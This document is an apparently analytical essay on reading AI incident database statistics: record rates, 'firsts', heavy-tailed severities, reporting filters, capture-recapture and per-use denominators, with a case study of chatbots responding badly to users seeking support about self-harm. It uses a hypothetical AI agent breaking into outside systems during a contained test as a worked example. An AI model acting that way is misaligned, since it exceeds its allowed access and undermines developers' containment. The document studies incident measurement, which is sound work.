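Growth in the number of incidents also produces records. If a database adds the same number of cases every year, the tenth year has a 10% chance of containing the worst case so far, and the twentieth year has a 5% chance. If the total grows by 41% a year, the chance is 29% every year. If it doubles each year, the chance is 50%, so a new worst case would arrive every other year on average, even if the typical incident became no more severe. *Records in a changing world* gives the general result that the rate of new records settles at a constant when the population they come from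 grows exponentially.

Several records in quick succession are stronger evidence that incidents are getting worse. The chance that the i-th case sets a record is 1/i, so the expected number of records among cases 1,201 to 1,697 is

1/1,201 + 1/1,202 + … + 1/1,697 ≈ 0.35

The chance of two or more records in those eleven months is about 5%, and the chance of three or more is about 0.5%. An analyst who saw the record for deaths broken three times in that period would have good reason to doubt that the distribution of severities was unchanged.

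### The first of its kind

Almost any event becomes unprecedented if the description is detailed enough. Take "the first break-in by an AI agent, against a company, during a test". Each added phrase removes some of the earlier cases that might have counted as precedents. Suppose there are 1,700 earlier incidents, and each detail in the description independently fits one in ten of them:

| Details in the description | Expected earlier matches | Chance of no earlier match |
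|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | practically zero |
| 2 | 17 | 1 in 26 million |
| 3 | 1.7 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.017 | 98% |

A writer who notes ten such details about an incident can choose three of them in 120 ways, and would probably find a combination that had never occurred before.

Firsts also depend on exposure, and when use is growing fast, most of the opportunities for a first are recent. Suppose AI agents had completed one million tasks by the end of last year and have completed another four million this year. If exactly one of those five million tasks went wrong in a particular way, and the risk per task never changed, there is an 80% chance that it happened this year.

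Reporters sometimes turn a first occurrence directly into a probability. After a failure of Britain's air traffic control system, news outlets described the cause as a "one in 15 million" event. The social media account standupmaths pointed out that the official report actually said the system had never met this scenario in more than 15 million flight plans. If the first failure comes after 15 million plans, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 600 million. That range covers only the scenario that investigators identified afterwards, and the chance that some unforeseen scenario would bring the system down must have been higher.

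To judge a first, an analyst can remove the details one at a time and see whether precedents appear. In the example above, the cause of the break-in probably had little to do with whether the victim was a company or a university, so if an earlier agent broke into a university, "first against a company" means very little. "During a test" could matter more, because developers run tests under conditions that are supposed to contain the agent. The analyst should also check how many opportunities there had been for such an event, and whether anyone would have noticed an earlier one.

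A first is most informative when someone described the category before the event, many opportunities had passed without a case, and people had been watching for one. Suppose a developer lists "an agent breaks into an outside system" as a warning sign and monitors ten million tasks without seeing it. It then releases a new model, and a break-in happens within 100,000 tasks. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for an event that has not happened yet gives a 1% chance of a break-in this soon if the new model is no different from the old one, so the developer should suspect that the new model is more prone to break-ins.

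The first incident of its kind can be important without being evidence of a trend. If a company has claimed that its agents cannot reach the internet from a test, one agent that does so disproves the claim, no matter how many other tests went well.

### When one event dwarfs the rest

Some records exceed everything before them by so much that they seem to need a separate explanation. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest terrorist attack in the data that Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They asked whether an attack of that size was improbable given the other attacks in the data.

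Their database listed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They set the threshold at 2,749 deaths, the reported toll of the September 11 attack in New York, and removed that attack from the data so it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. They kept later attacks, so the main estimate is not what an analyst would have calculated in August 2001.

The sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, which means that very large attacks are rare but far more common than a bell curve implies. Among attacks with at least ten deaths, the sizes are consistent with a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people is

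(x / 10)^(−1.4)

An attack ten times as large is therefore about 25 times as rare. By this formula, about 1 in 2,600 attacks that kill at least ten people will kill at least 2,749. Since 994 attacks killed at least ten people, the expected number that large is 994/2,600, or 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), about 32%.

Clauset and Woodard use this as a check on a more careful method. They drew a new set of attacks at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, fitted a curve to the largest, and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which fit the data about as well as the power law but make enormous attacks rarer:

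| Attacks included | Curve for large attacks | Chance of at least one with 2,749+ deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1968–2007 | Power law from ten deaths | 30% |
| All, 1968–2007 | Power law, starting point estimated | 35% |
| All, 1968–2007 | Stretched exponential | 19% |
| All, 1968–2007 | Log-normal | 11% |
| Before 1998, mainly international | Power law | 48% |
| A second database, 1970–2007 | Power law | 53% |
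| OECD countries only | Power law, starting point estimated | 3% |
| OECD countries only | Power law from ten deaths | 22% |

The headline range of 11% to 35% comes from the first four rows. The uncertainty is wider, since the 90% confidence interval around the 35% estimate alone runs from 18% to 67%. The fifth row is the closest to a forecast from before the attacks, and it makes an attack that deadly look more likely.

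Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected to treating all attacks alike. He noted that the database classed the September 11 attacks under "other" weapons, a category for which Clauset and Woodard's estimate was only about 6%. He also refitted the curve for explosives, giving the 43 deadliest bombings a separate slope, and the estimated chance fell from 37% to about 4%. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible curves are more likely to fit noise when there are few large events, and that simple curves offer some protection against this. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in another discussion of the paper, tested the method on simulated data with known answers. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

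These percentages are rough, but even Mohler's lower figures are around 1 in 20, which is not extremely rare. The mean and standard deviation make the attack look far less likely. If attack sizes follow the power law above, but only up to 500 deaths (roughly the size of the second-largest attack), their mean is 28 deaths and their standard deviation is 38. An attack with 2,749 deaths is then about 72 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, the probability of that has more than a thousand zeros after the decimal point.

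The standard deviation is unstable. Adding that one attack to the 994 others raises it from 38 to 94. Without the cap, this power law has infinite theoretical variance, so the standard deviation does not converge as more data are added. The mean is finite, at 35 deaths, but 83% of attacks kill fewer people than that, and the largest 1% account for about 27% of all deaths.

Heavy tails also make it more common for a record to beat the previous one by a wide margin. Under the same power law, a new record is at least double the old one 38% of the time, and at least five and a half times as large 9% of the time. Under a bell curve, records after the first few usually exceed the previous one only slightly. Whether AI harms have a tail like terrorism's is a separate empirical question. Until someone has checked, a record that doubles the previous one is weak evidence of a new process.

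### Correcting too much

A person who wants to dismiss an anomaly can always think of more places where it might have occurred. Particle physicists have had to decide how many places to count, because they look for new particles as bumps in graphs that contain many random bumps. They distinguish the local probability, of a random bump at least as high as the one observed at one particular mass, from the global probability, of such a bump anywhere in the search. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) reports that for the Higgs boson, one experiment found a local probability of 1.7 in a billion and a global one of 1.7 in ten million. Even after this hundredfold correction, such a bump was still extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

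Weaker bumps often disappear. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes one that appeared in two experiments at about the same mass, with local probabilities of roughly 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 3,000. It went away with more data.

"Anywhere" can be defined in more than one way. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) lists several definitions, including any reasonable mass, anywhere in the current analysis, and anywhere in all the analyses by the same team. It recommends choosing one before the analysis and stating it in the publication.

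The choice of comparison set can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a new type of airliner makes up 1% of all flights and has two crashes within five months. At the 2004–2013 crash rate, the chance of two or more crashes for that type in a given five-month window is about 1 in 1,500. With 100 equally common types and 24 such windows in a decade, there is an 80% chance that some type will have two crashes in some window, so the pair is unsurprising. But engineers already know that new designs can have undiscovered flaws, which is a reason to look only at new types. If three new types enter service during the decade, and only the first two years of each count, there are about 15 windows and the chance of such a pair is 1%. The blog Continuations argues that two crashes with the same equipment strongly suggest a problem with the aircraft, especially when pilots have complained and the manufacturer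 has made known changes. I would add that the reason for narrowing the set has to come from outside the crash count.

Bayes' rule accounts for extra comparisons in the prior probability. Suppose a company expects four failures a year of a certain type and gets twelve. The chance of twelve or more at the old rate is about 1 in 1,100. If the company tracks 1,000 such types, the chance that at least one would look this bad by luck is 60%, so a company that corrects for all of them would dismiss a real tripling as chance. But a count of twelve is about 178 times as likely if the rate has tripled as if it hasn't changed, and this likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how many other types the company tracks. If the company had no reason to suspect this type more than any other and gave a tripling a 1-in-1,000 chance beforehand, the probability is now 15%. If it had just changed the software responsible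 and gave a tripling a 20% chance, the probability is now 98%.

New data can show whether a cluster is more than chance, even without agreement on how many comparisons to count. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* calls anomaly detection a tool for screening, not discovery. An analyst who notices a suspicious type of AI failure in October can write down its definition then and count new cases from November, so that the category is defined before the new data arrive. Waiting is risky if the failures are dangerous, and an airline regulator would not wait for a third crash before inspecting the planes. Inspection may also find the shared cause sooner than another year of counting would.

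## What do AI incident databases count, and what do they miss?

An AI incident database is mostly a collection of news stories that people or programs have sorted into events. The three best-known databases differ in who sorts the stories.

Contributors send articles, legal filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database has received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors made 84% of them. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically. By September 21, 2026, the database's identifiers had reached 1,697.

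The OECD's monitor uses large language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. This method produces many more cases. The monitor had 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026. According to Help Net Security, it has recently averaged more than 300 a month, compared with about 30 a month at the AI Incident Database in 2025.

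The third is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, which also relies on public submissions and human editors. *Whose Risks Count?* combined its September 2026 records with those of the AI Incident Database and found 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016. The AI Incident Database had at most 1,697 incidents, so at least 1,175 of the combined total must appear only in AIAAIC.

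The amount of harm that one entry represents varies within each of these collections. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about the same death can become a new incident.

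The AI Incident Database had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but two of them described large-scale harm, and together the 12 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances.

Editors cannot fully solve this with better rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for every family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. Severity is also hard to judge. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

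### Two totals for one year

The AI Incident Database has two published totals for 2025. In January 2026, Voice&Data reported 346 incidents, based on an analysis by the research group Cybernews. Stanford's AI Index gives 362, according to Help Net Security. Neither article explains the difference.

The most likely reason is that the analysts copied the database on different dates. Contributors keep submitting cases from 2025 after the year ends, and 16 extra incidents are only about two weeks' worth at that year's pace. The analysts may also have assigned incidents to years differently. An event in December 2024 that newspapers covered in January 2025 would count toward 2024 by event date but 2025 by report date. Editors can also change the count by merging or splitting entries.

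The two totals for 2025, 362 and 346 incidents, differ by less than 5%, but the difference affects borderline results. If incidents are independent, the probability of 40 or more in a given month is about 1 in 20 with a total of 362 and about 1 in 36 with 346. Growth since 2024 is 55% with the higher total and 48% with the lower one. A fair comparison of the two years should also allow the same time for cases to be entered, for example by counting only those entered within three months of each year's end.

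### Six filters

An event must pass six filters to enter a database, and most harmful events don't pass them all. Mengesha and colleagues give examples of events that are likely and unlikely to get through.

An incident database is likely to include an American chatbot's shocking answer if a user's screenshot of it goes viral and the company issues a statement. It is unlikely to include a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, and may blame the bank or their own income. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

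The pass rates below are invented to show how the filters combine. Each rate is the share of events that pass a filter, out of those that passed the earlier ones.

| Filter | Shocking chatbot answer | Unfair credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 20% |
| Attribution to AI | 95% | 25% |
| Recording | 99% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 10% |
| Capture by the database | 70% | 20% |
| Fit with the database's scope | 95% | 80% |
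| **All six** | **56%** | **0.04%** |

If 100 chatbot failures and 100,000 credit-scoring failures occurred, the database would record about 56 of the chatbot failures and 40 of the credit-scoring failures. Credit-scoring failures would therefore look rarer, even though they were a thousand times as common.

Better reporting raises the recorded count most for incidents that were rarely disclosed before. Suppose newspapers take an interest in credit algorithms and the disclosure rate rises from 10% to 50%. The recorded count rises fivefold, even though lenders treat applicants no worse than before. Better reporting could raise the count of shocking chatbot answers by only about 5%, because 95% of them are already disclosed. So a sudden rise in an obscure category is weaker evidence of more harm than an equal rise in a category that journalists have covered closely for years.

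### The people behind the counts

Changes in how a database collects reports can look like changes in the number of AI incidents. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a drop in reports to the AI Incident Database in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not to a decline in incidents. The paper is a student project that was not peer reviewed, and it does not specify the limitation. If it is right, 2022 is a poor baseline for measuring growth, because a comparison with 2023 would combine a recovery in data collection with any effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

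The reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). A country may have few recorded incidents because its AI systems are safe or because its media publish in another language. Contributors also submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover.

Individual contributors strongly influence how many reports an incident has. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, ranging from 1 to 58 reports per incident. Often a single prolific submitter had supplied many of an incident's reports, so the number of reports is not a reliable measure of public attention. One such submitter described searching until new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out.

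Submitters' interests may also influence which incidents enter the database. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect that the focus on policing may partly reflect the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. This is another reason to doubt that recorded incidents are independent. If one editor spends a week searching for one product's failures, several unrelated failures can appear in the database together.

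### A test against mandatory reports

Researchers can rarely check a news-based database against a more complete record, but they can for self-driving cars in California. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report how many miles the cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. They count 85 months in this period, but it has 74, so their exact figures should be treated with some caution.

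The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Late reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. The mean reporting delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days, but when Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation never exceeded 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

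They also sorted each month into one of six phases, which range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

This is close to zero. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months and the phase scheme never assigned "no evidenced occurrence" to the DMV data. But even when the database had an incident, the phases matched in only 13 of the 39 months.

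The clearest failure involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. Yet self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly over the following six months, though the rise was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in media coverage. Someone relying on the database would have had no sign that most of Cruise's collisions had stopped.

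Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage reports to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 self-driving incidents, while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The number of incidents per month was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over four years. That drop is large relative to the average rate of 1.67, but a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 27% of the time even with no underlying trend. The researchers say the result suggests that growing use rather than growing danger drove the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that explanation but too noisy to establish it.

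### How far does the California result extend?

The test was harsher on the database than it looks, because the two series would have differed even if the database had captured every relevant event. The DMV data cover only California, whereas the database's incidents came from several places. They also included cases involving Teslas under human supervision and allegations from 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

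Small numbers also weaken a correlation. Suppose that collisions average m a month with variance V, and that the database records each one with the same probability p, so there is no selection effect. The expected correlation between collisions and recorded incidents is then approximately

√( pV / (pV + (1 − p)m) )

If collisions average ten a month with a standard deviation of five (so V is 25) and the database records a fair sample of 8% of them, the correlation between its monthly counts and the true counts would be only about 0.42. The observed correlation is 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.34, which excludes 0.42. In this example, small numbers would explain much of the weak correlation, and the rest could come from selective reporting or from differences in what the two sources cover.

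The result is therefore strong evidence against using sparse news-based counts to track a risk from month to month. It is much weaker evidence against using them to detect large changes over many years, because a tenfold rise in deaths could be obvious in the database even if monthly changes were meaningless. The test also provides no direct evidence about the OECD monitor, which has many more cases and different errors.

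Coverage could be better or worse for other kinds of incident. Most collisions in the DMV data were probably too minor to make the news, but fatal crashes attract reporters, so a database restricted to deaths might match official records well. Coverage of harms like the credit-scoring example would probably be worse, because nobody may notice them. There are few opportunities to check this. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the EU AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires companies' incident reports to be made public.

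Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from the database by reading the cases. Using its reports, they identified three turning points for self-driving cars in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a sensible way to use the material, but it is a weak test because the readers already knew the industry's history. A fairer test would ask experts to date the turning points in an unfamiliar industry, then compare their answers with official records.

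### Adjusting for late reports

The latest months in a database usually look too quiet because some of their incidents haven't been reported yet. If delays have been stable in the past, an analyst can correct for this:

**estimated final count = recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by now**

Suppose that a database normally receives half of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 75% a month later, 90% after two months and all of them after three. At the end of September, an analyst sees this:

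| Month | Recorded so far | Share normally recorded by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| July | 36 | 90% | 40 |
| August | 30 | 75% | 40 |
| September | 20 | 50% | 40 |

The corrected number of incidents is the same as in June, although the raw count has halved. But the correction overestimates incidents if reporting speeds up. If 80% of September's 40 incidents have already been reported, the analyst sees 32, divides by 50% and wrongly concludes that incidents have surged to 64.

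Reporting delays are hard to measure because a few very late reports can dominate the average. For self-driving incidents, the mean delay was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of about 17 days. For deepfakes (AI-generated audio, images or video that impersonate someone), they found a median delay of one day after 2021, while incidents before 2019 often took several years to appear. Reporting has probably become faster, but an incident that happened last month cannot yet have a recorded delay of a year, so part of the apparent improvement may be due to late reports that haven't arrived.

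Corrections also magnify chance variation. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the newest month's count of deepfake incidents by up to five. At a factor of five, four recorded incidents become an estimated 20, and the random error grows from about two incidents to about ten. An analyst looking for anomalies would do better to wait a few months before judging that month, unless the incidents are too dangerous to put off.

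No delay correction can recover incidents that nobody will ever report.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the marked fish probably make up a tenth of the population. Epidemiologists also use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their records.

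With incident databases, being on the first list acts as the mark. Suppose that list A has 200 incidents, list B has 300, and 60 are on both. List A contains 60 of list B's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is

200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000

The two lists together have 440 different incidents, so about 560 are missing from both. The 95% margin of random error is roughly 190 in either direction.

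This calculation requires the two lists to cover the same kinds of incident over the same period, and the analyst to be able to tell when two entries describe the same event. Most importantly, being on one list must not make an incident more likely to be on the other. News-based databases almost certainly violate this last condition. Mengesha and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many sources.

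Suppose that there really are 1,000 incidents, but only 400 get into the news. List A picks up half of those 400 and list B picks up three quarters, independently of each other. Neither finds any of the other 600. The lists have 200 and 300 incidents, just as before, but now 150 are on both (400 × 0.5 × 0.75). The estimate is

200 × 300 / 150 = 400

The method correctly estimates the number of incidents in the news but leaves out the 600 that were never reported there. Longer lists would reduce the random error, but neither they nor a third news-based list would bring those 600 into the estimate, because all of the lists draw on the news.

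Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the analyst recognises only 100 of the 150 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 600. Missed matches are a serious risk with the OECD monitor, where one event can have several entries, and with AI Incident Database entries that cover many events.

Some incident lists that look independent share a source. MIT's tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, so almost every incident in the tracker should also be in the database. A capture-recapture estimate based on the two would therefore show hardly any missing incidents, however many there really were. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims, hospital records or companies' internal logs.

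### Bounds on what is missing

Analysts who cannot estimate the missing cases can still examine how much those cases could change a conclusion. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using two methods with incident databases. The first, developed by the economist Charles Manski, calculates bounds on a result by allowing the missing data to take any possible value. The second, developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, tests how strong a hidden bias would have to be to overturn a result.

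The simplest way to bound the number of incidents is to treat the number recorded as a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues do this with recorded harm, arguing that underreporting is so widespread that even a database with some overcounting usually gives a reasonable lower bound. This seems right for broad totals, but it can fail for narrow categories. The 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm in 2025 contained only three individual cases, so 77 would not have been a safe minimum for the number of cases. The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms, and some allegations may be false.

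When a database misses incidents, the true share of any one type can lie within a very wide range. Voice&Data reports that 179 of the 346 incidents recorded in 2025, or 52%, involved deepfakes. If the database recorded half of all incidents, it missed another 346, and anywhere from none to all of those could have involved deepfakes, so the true share is between 26% and 76%. If it recorded only 5% of incidents, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

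An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how selective the database is, an approach similar to Rosenbaum's method. If deepfake incidents are between one fifth and five times as likely as other incidents to be recorded, their true share is between 18% and 84%. The factor of five is a judgement, but it is explicit, so others can argue for a different one.

The same approach can be applied to growth. The recorded count rose by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. The true growth factor is

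**recorded growth × recording probability in 2024 ÷ recording probability in 2025**

The true number of incidents would have tripled if the recording probability had halved, and fallen by 22% if it had doubled. For better recording to explain the entire rise, the recording probability would have had to increase by 55%, say from 5% to 7.8%. A small change at each of the six filters, raising its pass rate from 60% to just under 65%, would be enough.

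## Are AI systems failing more often, or used and watched more?

Either better recording or heavier use could explain the whole 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's count between 2024 and 2025. To find out whether the systems themselves got worse, an analyst has to divide the number of failures by some measure of use. Several measures are usually available, and the failure rate can rise by one while falling by another.

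### Per patient, per decision or per output

Santoro could divide its incident count by patient encounters, AI-assisted decisions or outputs. The choice can change whether the incident rate rises or falls between two years, though within a single year it changes only the units.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system in 100,000 patient encounters one year and 120,000 the next. Doctors also rely on it more in the second year, so in each encounter it informs six decisions instead of two and produces 1,500 outputs instead of 300. AI-related injuries rise from 20 to 36.

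| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related injuries | 20 | 36 | +80% |
| Injuries per 10,000 patient encounters | 2.0 | 3.0 | +50% |
| Injuries per 10,000 AI-assisted decisions | 1.0 | 0.5 | −50% |
| Injuries per million outputs | 0.67 | 0.20 | −70% |

A patient deciding whether to worry about a hospital stay needs the rate per encounter, which has risen by 50%. An engineer who wants to know whether the system gives better advice should start with the rate per decision, which has halved. That rate could still mislead, because doctors may have started using the system for easy decisions while it remained just as bad at the hard ones. The rate per output is probably the easiest to compute from the system's logs and the least useful, since a vendor could halve it by splitting every summary in two.

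Health services have long worked with incident counts that lack a good denominator. NHS England's *Monthly data on patient safety incident reports* warned against using the data to judge whether incidents were becoming more or less common. The figures use the date staff recorded an incident, which can be long after it happened. They are meant partly to help organisations notice under-reporting, so a low count may mean that incidents are going unreported.

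A denominator can also measure the wrong thing. According to the web page for OECD's *AIM*, the incident monitor that sorts news stories, AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI investment, even if every system failed as often as before. The share helps a reader judge whether journalists have become preoccupied with failures, but it has little to do with how safe the systems are.

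### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate use from harm. They take the conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many each year the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This question defines the denominator (conversations seeking support) and the harm to count (bad responses) before anyone looks at the data.

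Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and the OECD monitor's raw count rose from 8 to 77. These counts alone don't show that chatbots became six to ten times as dangerous.

To estimate the true numbers, Mengesha and colleagues started with figures from OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published test results for different models. From these, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that ChatGPT's default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

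They then estimated how many people in the United States used any chatbot each week. They combined ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers, the roughly 18% of its users who are American, and its share of web traffic to chatbots. The result was about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's percentages to all of them gives:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
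| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per conversation fell by about 44%, although the total number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds.

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while harm per use falls. They would call it "escalating" if harm per use were also rising. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values from those ranges. Their classifier gave a 58.6% chance of "mitigating", 9.8% of "escalating" and 31.6% of "unclassifiable", a category that includes draws in which either trend was too small to matter. So "mitigating" is about six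 times as likely as "escalating", but there is a substantial chance that the data support neither label.

### Dividing database entries by use

Comparing growth in use with growth in recorded incidents, without the harm estimates, would get the direction of change in risk wrong here. Use tripled while entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, so chatbots would seem to have become twice as dangerous per conversation. With the OECD's raw entries, they would seem more than three times as dangerous.

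The shortcut fails because it assumes a constant recording probability. If the estimates of Mengesha and colleagues are right, a sixfold rise in entries breaks down as

6 ≈ 3 (use) × 0.56 (harm per use) × 3.6 (entries per harmful conversation)

The last factor is about 5.8 for the OECD monitor. Some of that increase came from articles that didn't describe a new victim. Of the 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which researchers elicited harmful responses, and three were stories about a general pattern, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

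Both of the entries for 2024 were individual suicides, so individual cases tripled from two to six. In the OECD monitor they rose from one to three. That matches the estimated growth in use, which would mean no change in risk per conversation. But the numbers are so small that, even if the cases are independent, a rise from two to six is compatible with anything from a halving of the underlying rate to a thirtyfold increase. The counts also measure a different outcome, since a bad response rarely ends in a death that reaches the news.

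### How much depends on one company?

The estimate's weakest assumption is that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell to about 60% by late 2025, and its competitors may not have made the same improvements. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that, as of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

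The assumption matters most from August 2025, because the estimated rate of bad responses stayed at 60% until then. If weekly users rose in a straight line during 2025, the published inputs give monthly figures as well as yearly totals close to the ones above. The last column shows the figures if other chatbots handled 40% of the conversations from August and did not improve.

| Month in 2025 | Conversations seeking support | Harmful, if all chatbots improved like ChatGPT | Harmful, if only ChatGPT improved |
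|---|---|---|---|
| January | 470,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| July | 1,070,000 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| December | 1,580,000 | 130,000 | 450,000 |

Harm per conversation would still have fallen if only ChatGPT improved, but by 27% instead of 44%, with about 5.4 million harmful conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million. Even if every conversation with the other chatbots had gone wrong from August, the rate would have fallen by about 12%.

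The total is more sensitive to which chatbots improved. If all of them did, harmful conversations were less than half as common in December 2025 as in January, even though the yearly total had risen. If only ChatGPT improved, they were about 60% more common. We therefore can't tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking at the start of 2026 without knowing how the other chatbots behaved. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their classifier misses reversals within a year, and 2025 may well have contained one.

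The ChatGPT figures also have problems. OpenAI's percentages came from tests on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, so the rate of bad responses in ordinary conversations could be much lower. If it was lower by the same proportion in both years, the estimated totals would be too high but the trend would be right. OpenAI also published no results for models older than GPT-4o. Its models are less reliable in long conversations, and several of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

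An error in the number of users would have little effect on the rate, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful conversations by multiplying the number of conversations by the share with bad responses. If they overestimated conversations by half in both years, they also overestimated harm by half, and the errors cancel. The reported fall in harm per conversation is in effect a fall in the failure rate on OpenAI's tests. The random draws treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, so they don't account for this cancellation.

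An average can also hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, and teenagers are heavy users of character chatbots, which companies design to be agreeable. Character.AI, the largest such service, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analyzing teenagers and character platforms separately, and either analysis could give the opposite result from the overall one.

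A usable denominator for deliberate misuse is often impossible to find. Fraudsters don't report how many people they tried to deceive, and failed attacks leave few traces. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud, in which criminals imitate someone's voice, but only by dividing the incident count by the whole population at risk instead of the number of people targeted. That population hardly changes from year to year, so the rate shows almost the same trend as the count.

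### When total harm matters more

A government deciding how many crisis counsellors to fund needs to know how many people are in danger, and that number can rise even as the risk per conversation falls. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about their own labels, noting that "Mitigating" can describe a large and growing problem.

Total harm falls only if harm per use shrinks by a larger factor than use grows. If use triples, harm per use must fall by two thirds to keep the total from rising. In the self-harm estimates it fell by 44%, which was not enough to offset the growth in use over the year as a whole. A falling total is a demanding standard for a product that is spreading quickly, because a developer could reduce harm per use every year without meeting it.

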